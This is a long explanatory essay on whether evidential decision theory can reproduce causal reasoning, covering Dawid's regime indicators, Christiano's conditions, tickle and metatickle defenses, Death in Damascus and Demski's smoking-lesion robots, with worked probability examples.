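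The statistician Philip Dawid has worked this idea out in the most detail. His *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2021) describes most causal inference as "assisted decision making". In his example, a person with a headache is deciding whether to take aspirin and has data on other people's headaches. She may judge that her headache, if she takes aspirin, is exchangeable with the headaches of those who took it. If so, a theorem of Bruno de Finetti's lets her treat them all as draws from one unknown distribution, which she can learn from the data and apply to herself. If she can also treat her headache without aspirin as exchangeable with the headaches of those who didn't take it, she has everything she needs to decide.

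Suppose she suspects that aspirin went mainly to people with evening headaches, which last longer than morning ones. She could regard all the headaches, including her own, as alike before anyone took anything, but not once she knows who was chosen for aspirin, because being chosen is a sign of a longer headache. Dawid identifies this failure of the headaches to remain alike in her judgment with confounding.

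The judgment depends on what she knows. If her headache is unusually severe, she may have to compare it only with other severe ones. She could also use her own past headaches instead of other people's, which might give her a different and more relevant distribution. Dawid concludes that there is no single objective distribution for her to discover. The LessWrong contributor's trouble in naming the right group is therefore an ordinary problem in prediction, and causal theorists face it too.

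Before treatment, the new patient is exchangeable with all 1,000 patients in the drug study, but not with the group that got the drug, since 80% of that group had bad vitals. After treatment, she is exchangeable with the patients who had the same vitals and got the same treatment. The doctor can therefore take the death rates from the matching groups and the mix of vitals from the whole study, as adjustment requires.

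These judgments contain no causal terms, but it is hard to see how anyone could make them without knowing how the doctors chose whom to treat. Dawid points out that the data include no patients whom the doctors chose for the drug but who went without it, so nobody can check whether being chosen is evidence about a patient's health beyond what the vitals provide. The most convincing reason to think it isn't would be that a randomizing device made the choice.

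### Regime indicators

Dawid writes these assumptions into the probabilities by adding a variable, F, which he calls a regime indicator. It records how the patient came to be treated or not. In the drug study it has three values:

- F = drug: someone makes the patient take the drug.
- F = none: someone keeps the drug from the patient.
- F = idle: the hospital's doctors decide as they usually do.

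The records all come from the idle regime, and the new doctor is choosing between the other two. She can't learn anything about those regimes from the records unless she assumes that some probabilities are the same in all three. Adjustment needs two assumptions of this kind:

- The regime makes no difference to how common bad vitals are.
- Among patients with the same vitals and the same treatment, the regime makes no difference to the risk of death.

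The derivation takes two lines. By the ordinary rules of probability,

P(death | F = drug) = Σ P(death | v, F = drug) · P(v | F = drug)

where v runs over the possible vitals. The assumptions let the doctor replace both terms on the right with frequencies from the records:

P(death | F = drug) = Σ P(death | v, drug, F = idle) · P(v | F = idle)

This is the back-door formula, which contains no do-operator, and its value is again 17.5%. The causal content lies in the two assumptions, each of which requires a probability to be the same across regimes.

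In the other story that fits the same table, a coin toss assigned the drug, and nurses took the vitals a day later. The assumption about how common bad vitals are is then false, because half of the patients in the records had bad vitals, but 80% would have them if everyone took the drug. The invariance that holds instead is that the regime makes no difference to the risk of death among patients with the same treatment. The doctor should then use the raw rates of 25% and 16%. The records are the same in both stories, so she has to learn which invariance holds from some other source.

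Dawid doesn't offer his framework as a defense of EDT. He treats the doctor's act as a free choice and gives it no probability, whereas Jeffrey gave acts probabilities like any other event. This matters little here, since Dawid shows that treating the indicators as random variables within a proof doesn't affect the results. More importantly, Dawid thinks it is usually reasonable to assume that a variable settled before the treatment decision has the same distribution whichever treatment the doctor applies. An agent who assumed this about Newcomb's opaque box would take both boxes. An evidential agent can accept the assumption for vital signs and reject it for the box, because she believes that the predictor's accuracy ties the contents to her choice.

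### What Pearl and Shpitser made of the indicators

Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, agreed that the indicator serves the same purpose as his do-operator. In 1993 he had also represented each intervention with an extra variable, but he dropped these variables because he thought them redundant. He objected that nobody can write down the right invariance assumptions without already having a causal picture in mind. He said that after working with Dawid's notation for 37 years, he still couldn't be sure that a list of such assumptions was complete, whereas he had no such trouble with a graph.

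Dawid (2022), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, a response to Pearl under the title of the earlier article, accepted most of this. He gave a simple example with a treatment T and an outcome Y:

F → T → Y

F → T ← Y

The two graphs fit the same data without F but have different implications once F is included. In the top graph, the chance of Y given T is the same whether T arose naturally or someone set it. In the bottom one, the regime makes no difference to Y, so setting T does not change Y. Dawid said that he would start from a graph that already included F, never from a graph of the observed data alone with an indicator added afterwards. He thought that leaving F out made it easy to overlook one's assumptions.

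Pearl also pointed out that the framework can't address counterfactual questions about individuals, such as whether a treated patient who died would have lived without the drug. This is a limitation for a court that has to assign blame, but to choose a treatment, the doctor only has to compare the chances of death under each option.

Shpitser's (2022) comment on Dawid's article was more sympathetic than his LessWrong posts might suggest. He doubted that causal inference is only about helping people decide, since researchers carry out many studies to establish scientific facts. But he liked that Dawid's framework requires interventions only where they make sense. He used the framework to derive the front-door formula for the stomach cancer problem, assuming only that someone could set the treatment.

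He also asked why the framework relied on graphs. Dawid (2022), in a reply also titled *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, answered that it didn't. Graphs are a convenient way to display some sets of assumptions, but one can do every derivation by algebra. He gave his own proof of the front-door formula, which rests on three assumptions. Stated for the stomach cancer problem, they are:

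- The hidden cause is equally common in every regime.
- Given the treatment, the chance of having the bacteria depends on neither the hidden cause nor the regime.
- Given the hidden cause and the bacteria, the chance of cancer depends on neither the treatment nor the regime.

Write a for the treatment, m for the bacteria and h for the hidden cause. The assumptions give

P(cancer | F = a) = Σₘ P(m | a) · Σₕ P(cancer | h, m) · P(h)

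We can't compute the inner sum directly, because nobody recorded h. But the same assumptions imply that it equals Σₐ′ P(cancer | a′, m) · P(a′), which the records supply. In this example the bacteria protect against cancer, so the inner sum is lower with them (17.5%) than without them (30%), and the risk with the treatment again comes to 20%. In the earlier derivation, those two percentages were the cancer risks that would result from giving people the bacteria or removing them. In Dawid's proof they are facts about the observed probabilities, so the proof holds whether or not anyone could give people the bacteria or remove them.

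Each of Shpitser's treatment problems requires a probability of this kind. An agent who can condition only on the recorded variables still can't solve the problems that need adjustment, but an agent who can also condition on how a treatment came about can state the assumptions under which a formula is correct.

### One model for the records and the new patient

Finnian Lattimore and David Rohde's "Replacing the do-calculus with Bayes rule" (2019) puts the study and the new act into a single Bayesian model, so that the effect of the act is an ordinary prediction about one more case.

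For the drug study, such a model needs three groups of unknown quantities. Let θ be the share of patients with bad vitals, φ the study doctors' rates of treating patients with bad and good vitals, and δ the death rates for the four combinations of drug and vitals. The probability of a recorded patient's history is

P(v | θ) · P(drug or not | v, φ) · P(death or not | drug or not, v, δ)

The new patient has the same θ and δ. But φ drops out, because the new doctor isn't following the study doctors' rule. If she is considering act a, the probability that the patient has vitals v and dies is

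P(v | θ) · P(death | a, v, δ)

The doctor starts with prior probabilities for the unknown quantities, updates them on the 1,000 records, and sums over the values of v. If she treats every value of each quantity as equally likely at first, she gets a risk of 18.0% with the drug and 25.2% without it. These differ slightly from 17.5% and 25% because she has only 1,000 records, and the gap shrinks as the study grows.

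The only step that isn't routine is deciding what the new patient shares with the old ones:

| | Vitals taken before the drug | Vitals taken after the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Same for the new patient | How common bad vitals are | How common bad vitals are with the drug, and without it |
| Also the same | Death rate for each combination of drug and vitals | Death rate for each combination of drug and vitals |
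| Not the same | How often doctors treat each group | How often the coin assigns the drug |
| Risk with the drug | 17.5% | 25% |
| Risk without it | 25% | 16% |

A doctor who isn't sure when the nurses took the vitals can average the two columns, weighting each by her confidence in it. She should give the drug if she is more than about 55% confident that the vitals came first. More records of the same kind won't change her confidence if she thinks they are equally likely under either timing. A Bayesian therefore doesn't need do-notation, but she does need an opinion about which column is right before she sees the data.

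### Christiano's two conditions

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has given a general argument that evidential agents will reason causally in ordinary cases without having to treat causation as anything fundamental. He claims that EDT and CDT give the same advice under two conditions:

- The agent's beliefs satisfy all the independencies implied by a causal graph that includes the agent and the process by which she decides.
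- She evaluates each act given everything that went into her decision.

The argument is short. Let z stand for all the direct causes of her act x, and y for the outcome. The joint probability is P(z) · P(x | z) · P(y | x, z). An intervention on x removes the middle factor. Conditioning on both x and z divides by it. In either case it disappears, so

P(y | x, z) = P(y | do(x), z)

This explains why the doctor at the start of this section got the right answer. She based her choice on the study and her training, neither of which depends on this patient's vitals. There is therefore no back-door path from her choice to the patient's death, so the probability of death is the same given "I give the drug" as it is under do(drug).

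Shpitser called the argument confused. Causal graphs and statistical graphs are different kinds of object, he said, and A → B → C implies the same statistical beliefs as C → B → A. Christiano replied that the agent's decision also belongs in the graph:

Decision → A → B → C

Decision → A ← B ← C

The decision is evidence about C in the top graph but not in the bottom one, because there the only path from the decision to C has two arrows meeting at A. Suppose again that C is an infection, B a fever and A a thermometer reading. Then the bottom graph is the true one, and an agent who believes it thinks that people who decide to cool the thermometer are as likely as anyone else to have an infection. She therefore expects no benefit from cooling it. Here the decision plays the same role as Dawid's F. Shpitser's example is right about three recorded variables, but an agent who is choosing always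 has beliefs about a fourth variable, her decision.

Another reader objected that knowing the direct causes of one's decision is already causal knowledge. Someone else replied that any agent has to know what information she is basing her decision on, whatever her theory. A more technical objection was that EDT, unlike CDT, can't evaluate acts that the agent is certain she won't do. Those acts have probability zero, so the usual definition of conditional probability would require dividing by zero. The proposed remedy was to suppose that she has a tiny chance of doing each act by accident, and then let that chance shrink towards zero.

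Christiano doesn't claim that the theories always agree. If the agent has an exact copy, or someone predicts her by working through her reasoning, her act is correlated with events it doesn't physically cause. A graph with only physical causes then doesn't meet the condition on her beliefs, and the theories can recommend different acts.

He later described part of his argument as wrong, or at least badly incomplete. An agent may be unable to introspect on some of the inputs to her decision, so she can't condition on them even though she would like to. She is justified in ignoring their connection with the outcome only after she has taken their values into account.

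The drug study shows how much this can matter. Suppose the doctor half-notices how pale a patient is, without being aware of it. As a result (these numbers are invented), she gives the drug to 70% of patients with bad vitals and 30% of those with good ones. If she knows these rates but can't detect the impression itself, her own choice becomes evidence about the patient:

| | With the drug | Without it |
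|---|---|---|
| Chance of bad vitals, given her choice | 70% | 30% |
| Risk of death under EDT | 22.5% | 19% |
| Risk of death under CDT | 17.5% | 25% |

Under EDT she withholds a drug that helps every kind of patient, which is the same mistake as using the raw records. With rates of 60% and 40% she would still give it, at a risk of 20% instead of 22%, so a slight influence doesn't lead her to the wrong choice. Defenders of EDT can respond that she would notice her inclination to treat and could condition on that, which is the idea behind the "tickle defense". If that response fails, confounding can affect the agent's own act as well as the records, and choosing the right reference class won't remove it.

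### Can EDT recommend leaving things alone?

In *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (2022), the philosopher Olav Vassend argues against EDT in a way that doesn't depend on confounding. Vassend imagines someone with no technical skill deciding whether to try to repair a computer that works well but occasionally freezes. She reasons that leaving it alone won't affect how well it works and that tinkering will probably make it worse, so she should leave it alone.

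Vassend claims that EDT can't represent this reasoning. If E is the event that the computer works, he thinks an evidential agent would have to write it as

P(E | leave alone) = P(E), and P(E | tinker) < P(E)

But P(E) is an average of E's probabilities given each act, weighted by how likely she is to do it. If E's probability given one act equals that average, its probabilities given the others can't all be lower. He doesn't assume that she has definite probabilities for her own acts, only that some set of probabilities would make her beliefs fit together. For example, a student who thinks she has a 20% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she doesn't can't reasonably be 90% confident of passing.

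Vassend's proof works only if at least one kind of tinkering has a probability above zero, which he doesn't assume. If the agent is certain to leave the computer alone, both statements can be true, because Vassend allows conditional probabilities for acts that have no chance of happening. But he is right that the two statements conflict for any agent who might tinker.

Despite this, EDT still gives the right advice. Vassend also describes a causal system that works only if two of its parts are in the same state. Suppose they match 90% of the time when nobody interferes, but forcing one part into either state reduces this to 50%. An evidential agent compares 0.9 with 0.5 and leaves the system alone. If she thinks she has a 20% chance of interfering, her overall probability that it works is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. Leaving it alone then raises the probability from 0.82 to 0.9, which may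 be an odd way to describe doing nothing but doesn't affect the choice.

Vassend accepts that EDT can reach the verdict this way but argues that it has to give up too much to do so. If the computer has malfunctioned about once every three weeks, it seems natural to say that it has a 2/3 chance of getting through next week. An evidential agent who might tinker can't use 2/3 as her overall probability, because that also depends on how likely she is to tinker. But she can use it as her estimate of P(E | leave alone), since it comes from weeks in which she left the computer alone. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that she will tinker and that tinkering would cut the computer's chances to 1/3, her overall probability should be about 63%. Anyone forecasting whether the computer will survive the week would also want to account for the tinkering.

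The same point answers part of Vassend's objection to a more elaborate version of EDT, in which the agent keeps one probability distribution for the undisturbed system and another for the system together with her acts. Vassend sees no evidential reason to keep both. The agent needs only the second, because conditioning it on her leaving the system alone gives the first.

Vassend has a better argument about how agents justify their probabilities. If an evidential agent may adopt any conditional probabilities she likes, she can set P(cancer | smoking) equal to P(cancer | do(smoking)) and copy CDT in every case. EDT would then have no content of its own, so he concludes that EDT's defenders must say which probabilities an agent can justify on purely evidential grounds. They can reply that an agent's probabilities have to match what she actually believes. Someone who trusts Newcomb's predictor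 expects the million to be there if she takes one box and not if she takes both, so she can't simply stipulate the causal probabilities. But this requirement only limits what she may do with beliefs she already has, and doesn't explain how she should form them from a set of hospital records.

### The name and the information

Much of this argument is about what should be called EDT. Shpitser holds that anyone who uses causal methods is a causal decision theorist by definition. One of Christiano's readers agreed, and compared stretching the name EDT this way to relabeling cities on a map. Their view has some historical support, since Vassend notes that defenders of EDT have often wanted to reduce or eliminate the role of causation. But the two formulas differ in the probability they use to rank acts, and neither specifies how an agent should arrive at that probability. An epidemiologist who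 estimates a drug's effect and has no decision to make is using causal methods without following either theory.

Dawid, Pearl and Shpitser disagree much less about what information is needed. All three accept that the distribution of the recorded variables is not enough, and that someone has to judge what would stay the same if people were treated differently. They differ over whether to write this judgment with indicators, arrows or potential outcomes, which are the results a patient would have under each treatment. These differences may be mostly notational. *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* (2023) reformulates Dawid's theory. The reformulation is essentially equivalent to the original and has the same structure as a graphical theory of potential outcomes.

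Shpitser's charge that EDT has no language for confounding is correct for an agent whose probabilities cover only the variables in the records. But an agent who also has probabilities about her own act, and about how it differs from the acts of the doctors in the study, can express everything the adjustment formula requires. A causal theorist may fairly point out that she needs the same knowledge of how those doctors made their choices as a causal theorist does.

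## Does knowing one's own desires remove the misleading correlation?

The tickle defense of EDT turns on how the lesion leads people to smoke. Suppose it gives them a craving. An agent who notices her craving then already has all the evidence about the lesion that smoking could give her, so under EDT she has no reason to abstain. In the graph, the craving lies between the lesion and the act:

Smoking ← Craving ← Lesion → Cancer

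The only path from smoking to cancer runs through the craving, so the craving screens off smoking from cancer. To put numbers on this, suppose that everyone with the lesion has the craving, and so do a quarter of the people without it. Of those with the craving, 80% smoke, whether or not they have the lesion. Nobody else smokes. The 1,000 people from the original smoking table then divide as follows:

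| | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Craving and lesion | 160 | 40 |
| Craving but no lesion | 160 | 40 |
| Neither | 0 | 600 |

The totals are the same as before, with 320 smokers and 680 abstainers. But among people with the craving, half of the smokers and half of the abstainers have the lesion. An agent who feels the craving therefore puts her risk of cancer at 45.5% either way. Under EDT, smoking is worth 10 - 455 = -445 to her and abstaining is worth -455, so she smokes. The low cancer rate among abstainers came mostly from people who never wanted to smoke, and she knows she isn't one of them.

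Simon Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023) describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which an agent feels a tickle in her left little finger if the million is in the opaque box, and feels nothing if it isn't. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about what the box contains, so she takes both boxes under EDT as well as CDT.

Few agents have such a convenient signal. The lesion might also affect smoking in a way the agent doesn't feel, for example by making her reach for a cigarette without thinking. Smoking would then still be evidence of the lesion, even for an agent who knew about her craving.

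### Eells's metatickle

In the early 1980s, the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a rational agent always has a suitable signal, namely her knowledge of her own beliefs and desires. Philosophers call this a "metatickle". According to decision theory, beliefs and desires determine what a rational agent does, so Eells reasoned that a common cause can influence her act only through them.

Let T be a full description of her beliefs and desires, C the common cause, A her act, and S the state she cares about, such as whether she gets cancer. Saira Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the argument in steps. If C works only through T, then

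P(A | T, C) = P(A | T, not C)

Independence runs in both directions, so once the agent knows T, her act tells her nothing about C. If C is also the only link between A and S, it follows that

P(S | A, T) = P(S | T)

An agent who knows T therefore gets the same totals under EDT as under CDT. In Newcomb's problem, her beliefs and desires take the place of the craving:

Choice ← Beliefs and desires ← Predisposition → Prediction → Contents of the opaque box

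A common cause might instead change the agent's decision rule. Eells thought a rational agent could ignore this possibility, because she would expect whatever made her rational, such as her training, to have a much stronger influence. She also has to know her beliefs and desires accurately before she acts.

### Jeffrey's ratifiable acts

Jeffrey reached a similar conclusion without assuming a common cause. He held that an agent acts on the beliefs and desires she has at the end of deliberation, which may differ from those she started with. She should therefore judge her options by the probabilities she expects to have once she has decided. An act is *ratifiable* if it still looks best on the supposition that she has decided on it. If D is the decision to do A, and V is evidential expected utility, then A is ratifiable when

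V(A | D) ≥ V(B | D) for every alternative B

Suppose Newcomb's predictor is 90% accurate and foresees what the agent decides, but not a slip between her decision and her act. If she has decided on one box, there is a 90% chance that the million is there, even if she then takes both. Taking one box is worth $900,000 and taking both is worth $901,000, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. If she has decided on both boxes, taking one is worth $100,000 and taking both is worth $101,000, so two-boxing is ratifiable.

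This result depends on the assumption about slips. If the predictor foresees slips as accurately as decisions, an agent who decides on one box but takes both should expect the opaque box to be empty. Her act remains evidence of the prediction even after she has decided, so one-boxing becomes the ratifiable choice.

### Deliberation as a process

Eells and Jeffrey described the end of deliberation without explaining how an agent would get there. The philosopher Brian Skyrms modeled the process and found that it need not end where they expected. In his model, the agent has a probability x that she will end up taking both boxes, and she revises it as she deliberates:

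1. She works out the expected utility of each act from her current beliefs.
2. She raises the probability of the act that looks better, since she expects to follow her decision theory.
3. She treats her new inclination as evidence about the box, updates her beliefs and starts again.

Let M be the event that the million is in the box, and let g be P(M | one box) minus P(M | both boxes). With the usual prizes, one box looks better when g is above 0.001, so x falls when g is above 0.001 and rises when g is below it. With a 90% accurate predictor, g starts at 0.8. If g stayed at 0.8, she would become certain to take one box.

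But a constant gap would leave out what she learns about herself. Skyrms represented the metatickle by letting the gap shrink to zero as x approaches either 0 or 1, because an agent who is nearly certain what she will do learns little from doing it. For example, let g = 3.2 × x × (1 - x), which is 0.8 when she is evenly divided and 0 when she is certain.

An agent who starts at x = 0.5 moves toward one box. When x reaches 0.01, the gap is still about 0.03, so she keeps moving. She stops at about x = 0.0003, where the gap is 0.001 and the two acts look equally good. If x fell further, taking both boxes would look better and x would rise again. She ends up almost sure that she will take one box but, in Skyrms's words, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". To end up certain of taking both, she would have to start more than 99.97% sure of it.

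EDT therefore does not reach the promised agreement with CDT. When two acts look equally good, EDT arguably permits either, while CDT forbids taking one box. The act also remains evidence about the box's contents when deliberation stops, which Eells's argument was supposed to rule out.

Eells responded with a model in which an agent who feels pressure to act avoids getting stuck in indecision. Huttegger objects that this adds something new to EDT, since a tendency to hurry or procrastinate is not part of an agent's preferences about outcomes. It is also unclear why pressure to decide would lead the agent to take two boxes rather than one.

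### How Huttegger changes the process

Huttegger rejects Skyrms's assumption that the gap closes only as the agent becomes certain what she will do. She might learn everything relevant about her own beliefs and desires while still undecided. Huttegger therefore lets the two conditional probabilities change separately from x:

- If P(M | one box) is higher than P(M | both boxes), the first falls and the second rises.
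- If it is lower, the first rises and the second falls.
- Once they are equal, they stay equal.

As in Skyrms's model, the agent shifts toward whichever act currently looks better. Suppose the gap starts at 0.8 and halves at each step. Through the ninth step it stays above 0.001, and she leans further toward taking one box. After the tenth it is about 0.0008, so taking both boxes looks better and she starts shifting toward that. As the gap approaches zero, the advantage of taking both approaches $1,000, and she becomes certain that she will take both.

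As she deliberates, she reaches a point where the two acts look equally good. Skyrms's agent stops there, but Huttegger sees no reason why she should, since her act is still evidence about the box and more reflection could change the comparison. If her act becomes even slightly weaker evidence, taking both boxes looks better.

If the gap closes, two-boxing follows almost immediately. It is harder to show that deliberation would close the gap, and in Newcomb's problem it has to close almost completely. An agent who has taken account of everything she knows about herself will still take one box if she thinks the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

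Huttegger calls the proposal modest and accepts that deliberation won't always remove the correlation. An agent may reasonably believe that the predictor knows more about how she makes decisions than she does. In that case, the correlation may remain even if she thinks harder about her beliefs and desires.

The result therefore applies to agents who act with what Huttegger calls "integrity", which means they choose only on the basis of their beliefs, their desires and a decision rule they accept. An agent who suspects that hidden factors influence her choices doesn't see herself as choosing this way. Huttegger considers her position uncomfortable but not irrational. A causal agent can be in the same position, but she still takes both boxes because her rule ignores the correlation.

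### Death in Damascus

Khan applies Huttegger's model to a problem in which each choice is evidence that the other would have been better. Tereza meets Death in Damascus, and he tells her that he is coming for her tomorrow. His appointment book already says where, and he is a reliable predictor of where she will be. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Survival is worth 10 to her, and fleeing costs 1:

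| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 10 |
| Flee | 9 | -1 |

Neither act is ratifiable. Whether she decides to stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, she expects Death to be in the city she has chosen and would rather be in the other.

Under EDT, before any deliberation, she stays. If Death is 99% reliable, staying is worth 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 and fleeing is worth 0.01 × 9 - 0.99 × 1 = -0.9. She will probably die either way, so she may as well avoid the journey.

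Under CDT, her choice depends on how likely she thinks it is that Death will be in Aleppo. If that probability is p, staying is worth 10p and fleeing is worth 9 - 10p, so fleeing is better when p is below 0.45. But leaning toward fleeing raises p, and leaning toward staying lowers it, so she can't settle on either. Gibbard and Harper thought this instability was the correct result. The philosopher James Joyce developed a version of CDT in which she deliberates until the two acts look equally good, and then, if she can, leaves the choice to a random device. With these payoffs and a 99% reliable Death, she would flee with probability 0.449. (Khan gives 0.474, which doesn't fit the stated payoffs, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact figure.)

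Khan asks whether Huttegger's evidential agent would arrive at the same mixture. Let a be the probability that Death is in Aleppo if she stays, and b the probability that he is there if she flees. Staying is worth 10a and fleeing is worth 9 - 10b, so she prefers to stay when

a + b > 0.9

She starts with a = 0.01 and b = 0.99. Huttegger's model requires a and b to meet, but doesn't specify where, and her choice depends on where they do:

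| How the probabilities meet | Both end at | Value of staying | Value of fleeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| They move equally toward each other | 0.50 | 5 | 4 |
| b falls to match a | 0.01 | 0.1 | 8.9 |
| a rises to match b | 0.99 | 9.9 | -0.9 |

Khan finds equal movement the most plausible, because Tereza has no reason to trust one of her starting probabilities more than the other. The sum a + b then never changes, so her starting beliefs determine whether she stays or flees. Here the sum is 1, and she stays. If Death were only 80% reliable about people who flee, the sum would be 0.81, and she would flee. To reach the causal agent's mixture, her probabilities would normally have to follow some other path and become equal at exactly the right moment, which Khan considers contrived.

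Newcomb's problem doesn't have this difficulty, because the agent's choice depends on the difference between two probabilities. Any process that makes them equal therefore leads her to take both boxes, whatever value they share. In Death in Damascus, her choice depends on their sum, which can be above or below 0.9 when they are equal. Khan proves that the same contrast holds for a wide range of problems with two acts and two states, and concludes that the metatickle approach has so far failed to reconcile the theories in general.

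But the remaining disagreement is partly about belief. Once a and b are equal, EDT and CDT use the same probabilities, so a causal agent who shared Tereza's final beliefs would make the same choice. Joyce's agent differs because she still treats her inclination to flee as a sign that Death is in Aleppo.

### Agents who can't see their own motives

Lewis accepted that the tickle defense works for fully rational agents, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also guide people who fall short of this. Something besides their beliefs and desires may influence their choices, or they may not be able to tell how strong their desires are until they act. The doctor in the previous section who half-noticed that a patient was pale is one such person.

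Huttegger replies that CDT is demanding too, since an agent has to identify and weigh all the relevant causal relationships, and that we should compare the best version of each theory. Huttegger also cites Stalnaker's point that access to one's own beliefs need not be conscious. These replies are reasonable if the aim is to compare ideal agents, but they don't help the doctor, who would give the right treatment under CDT without knowing what had influenced her.

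In *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017), the AI researcher Abram Demski built a case to test this kind of ignorance. He thought the original smoking lesion problem was badly posed. The story requires people with the lesion to smoke more often. But if everyone followed EDT and knew the story, they would all abstain, and there would be no correlation to mislead them.

In his version, half the robots are "smoke-lovers", which value smoking at 10, and the other half value it at -1. All of them value being destroyed at -100. A hunter uses a list of serial numbers to destroy every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes. The part of a robot that makes choices uses its preferences, but the part that holds its beliefs has no access to them, so a robot can learn which type it is only from what it does.

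Suppose the robots follow EDT, and each has a 1% chance of smoking at random. If smoke-lovers smoked only at this rate, smoking would be no evidence of a robot's type, so they would want to smoke. But if they always smoked, smoking would be strong evidence that the hunter was coming, so they would want to abstain. One commenter calculated that smoke-lovers settle on smoking at 1.5 times the random rate. Of 1,000 robots of each type, 15 smoke-lovers and 10 others then smoke, so a robot that smokes has a 60% chance of being a smoke-lover. For a smoke-lover, smoking is worth 10 - 60 = -50, about the same as abstaining.

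So evidential smoke-lovers almost never smoke, and the hunter destroys them anyway. Under CDT, a smoke-lover smokes because smoking is worth 10 more to it whatever the hunter does. Demski added that the evidential robots would do no better by choosing a policy in advance, because they have no useful information to set aside.

Another commenter replied with a similar case that counts against CDT. A smoke-lover gets 10 from smoking if the hunter will destroy it, but -90 if not, because smoking would later make it ill. Abstaining is worth 0, and the other type never wants to smoke. A causal smoke-lover that thinks it is equally likely to be either type values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (-90) = -40, so it abstains. An evidential smoke-lover reasons that only a smoke-lover would choose to smoke, so if it smokes, the hunter will destroy it. It values smoking at 10 and smokes, which is the better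 choice.

Another commenter defended CDT even here, by comparing smoking to picking up a magic sword that helps good people and curses evil ones. Someone who can't tell whether she is good or evil, in a society where most people are evil, would be wise to leave the sword alone. She might get a warm feeling at the thought of wielding it and infer that she is good, but that feeling would be a tickle, which the robots don't have.

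The commenter who proposed the case against CDT blamed both failures on an inconsistency in the robots' design. When a smoke-lover considers the possibility that it is the other type, it still uses a smoke-lover's utilities. If the robots instead used each type's utilities for the possibility of being that type, every robot in Demski's original case would value smoking at 0.5 × (-90) + 0.5 × (-1) = -45.5 and abstaining at -50, as long as smoking was no evidence of its type. All the robots would then smoke, so smoking would be no evidence of type, and EDT and CDT would agree.

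Demski admitted that the robots were "simply a bad agent design", though he thought they were a fair model of one way in which people are ignorant of their own values. He would have preferred an example without this flaw, and a commenter suggested an agent that has a 50% chance of succeeding at a mission, where success is worth 100 and failure -1,000. The agent can give up 10 to run a calculation that will change its estimate to either 1% or 99%. The commenter argued that an evidential agent might skip the calculation, see itself attempting the mission, and infer that its chances must be 99%. Demski answered that the agent knows it hasn't run the calculation, so it can't infer the result from attempting the mission. The commenter then accepted that the example mainly showed how badly designed an agent must be for EDT and CDT to recommend different acts, at least where only its internal states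 link its act to the outcome. This is close to Christiano's condition that an agent evaluate each act given everything that went into its decision.

### The cost for one-boxers

If the metatickle defense succeeds in Newcomb's problem, EDT recommends taking both boxes. This suits someone who wants EDT to match CDT without using causal concepts. But many people favor EDT mainly because it recommends taking one box, and they would lose that reason. Huttegger says defenders of EDT must choose at the outset whether to stand by one-boxing or try to bring causal considerations into their theory.

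To smoke in the lesion case and still take one box, an evidential agent would need self-knowledge that removes the correlation between smoking and cancer but not the one between her choice and the prediction. With the utilities used earlier, she smokes if smoking raises her estimated risk of cancer by less than one percentage point, given what she knows about herself. She takes one box if doing so raises the probability of the million by more than 0.1 percentage points. She could meet both conditions if the lesion works through a craving she can feel, and the predictor can work out what her reasoning will lead her to choose before she finishes it.

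She would also have to reject Jeffrey's view that the probabilities that count are those at the end of deliberation. By then she knows which act her reasoning favors. If the predictor foresaw only that decision, she could gain $1,000 by switching to both boxes at the last moment. One-boxers can answer that a good enough predictor would have foreseen the switch too.

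## Is a deliberate choice an intervention or a piece of evidence?

The tickle defense tries to reconcile EDT and CDT by changing what the agent knows about her own motives. Glymour and Meek (1994), in *Conditioning and Intervening*, look instead at how she thinks her choice comes about. They argue that much of the dispute depends on which event she should condition on. If E is the event that she smokes, she can condition on E itself or on I, an action that brings E about. She can use Jeffrey's formula in both cases, and the result matches CDT if she regards her decision as an intervention and EDT if she doesn't.

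To apply this to the smoking lesion, we can add a variable for whether she chooses freely:

Free choice → Smoking ← Lesion → Cancer

"Freely" has a narrow meaning here. It means that nothing else in the graph, and in particular the lesion, influences her choice. An agent who is certain that she chooses freely therefore learns nothing about the lesion from what she does. With the figures from the original case, her chance of having it stays at 20% and her risk of cancer at 18.8%. An agent who is certain that she doesn't choose freely is like the smokers and abstainers in the population, whose risks are 45.5% and 6.2%. For an agent who is half certain, the risks lie midway between these. (This assumes that free agents smoke as often as everyone else. Otherwise smoking would also be evidence about whether she was free.)

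| Confidence that she chooses freely | Risk if she smokes | Risk if she abstains | Value of smoking | Value of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18.8% | 18.8% | -178 | -188 |
| 50% | 32.2% | 12.5% | -312 | -125 |
| 0% | 45.5% | 6.2% | -445 | -62 |

An agent who is 50% confident that the lesion had no influence on her choice will not smoke. To smoke, she would have to be more than about 97.5% confident. The required confidence is even higher in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor is right 95% of the time about people who don't choose freely, she should take both boxes only if she is more than 99.9% confident that she chooses freely.

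If Glymour and Meek are right, one-boxers and two-boxers can agree about how to choose and disagree only about the factual question of what causes the agent's decision. Hitchcock (2015), in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, takes up their proposal to understand CDT in terms of interventions. He recommends using a causal model to make one's assumptions explicit before deciding, and extends the method to cases involving crystal balls and time travelers.

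### A free choice can still be evidence

The philosopher Reuben Stern has found a gap in the argument. A causal graph shows which events are independent in their objective chances, but an agent chooses by her degrees of confidence, and events that are independent in their chances can still be correlated in her degrees of confidence.

Stern's *Correlation, Causation, and Choice* gives the example of two meteorologists who forecast rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai. Jim puts the chance of each at 80%, and Kim at 40%. Both think the two events are independent, and you know that one of the meteorologists is right about the chances. If you trust them equally, you should be 60% confident of bad air in Shanghai. If you then see rain in New Orleans, you should become more confident in Jim's forecasts, and your confidence in the bad air should rise to 67%.

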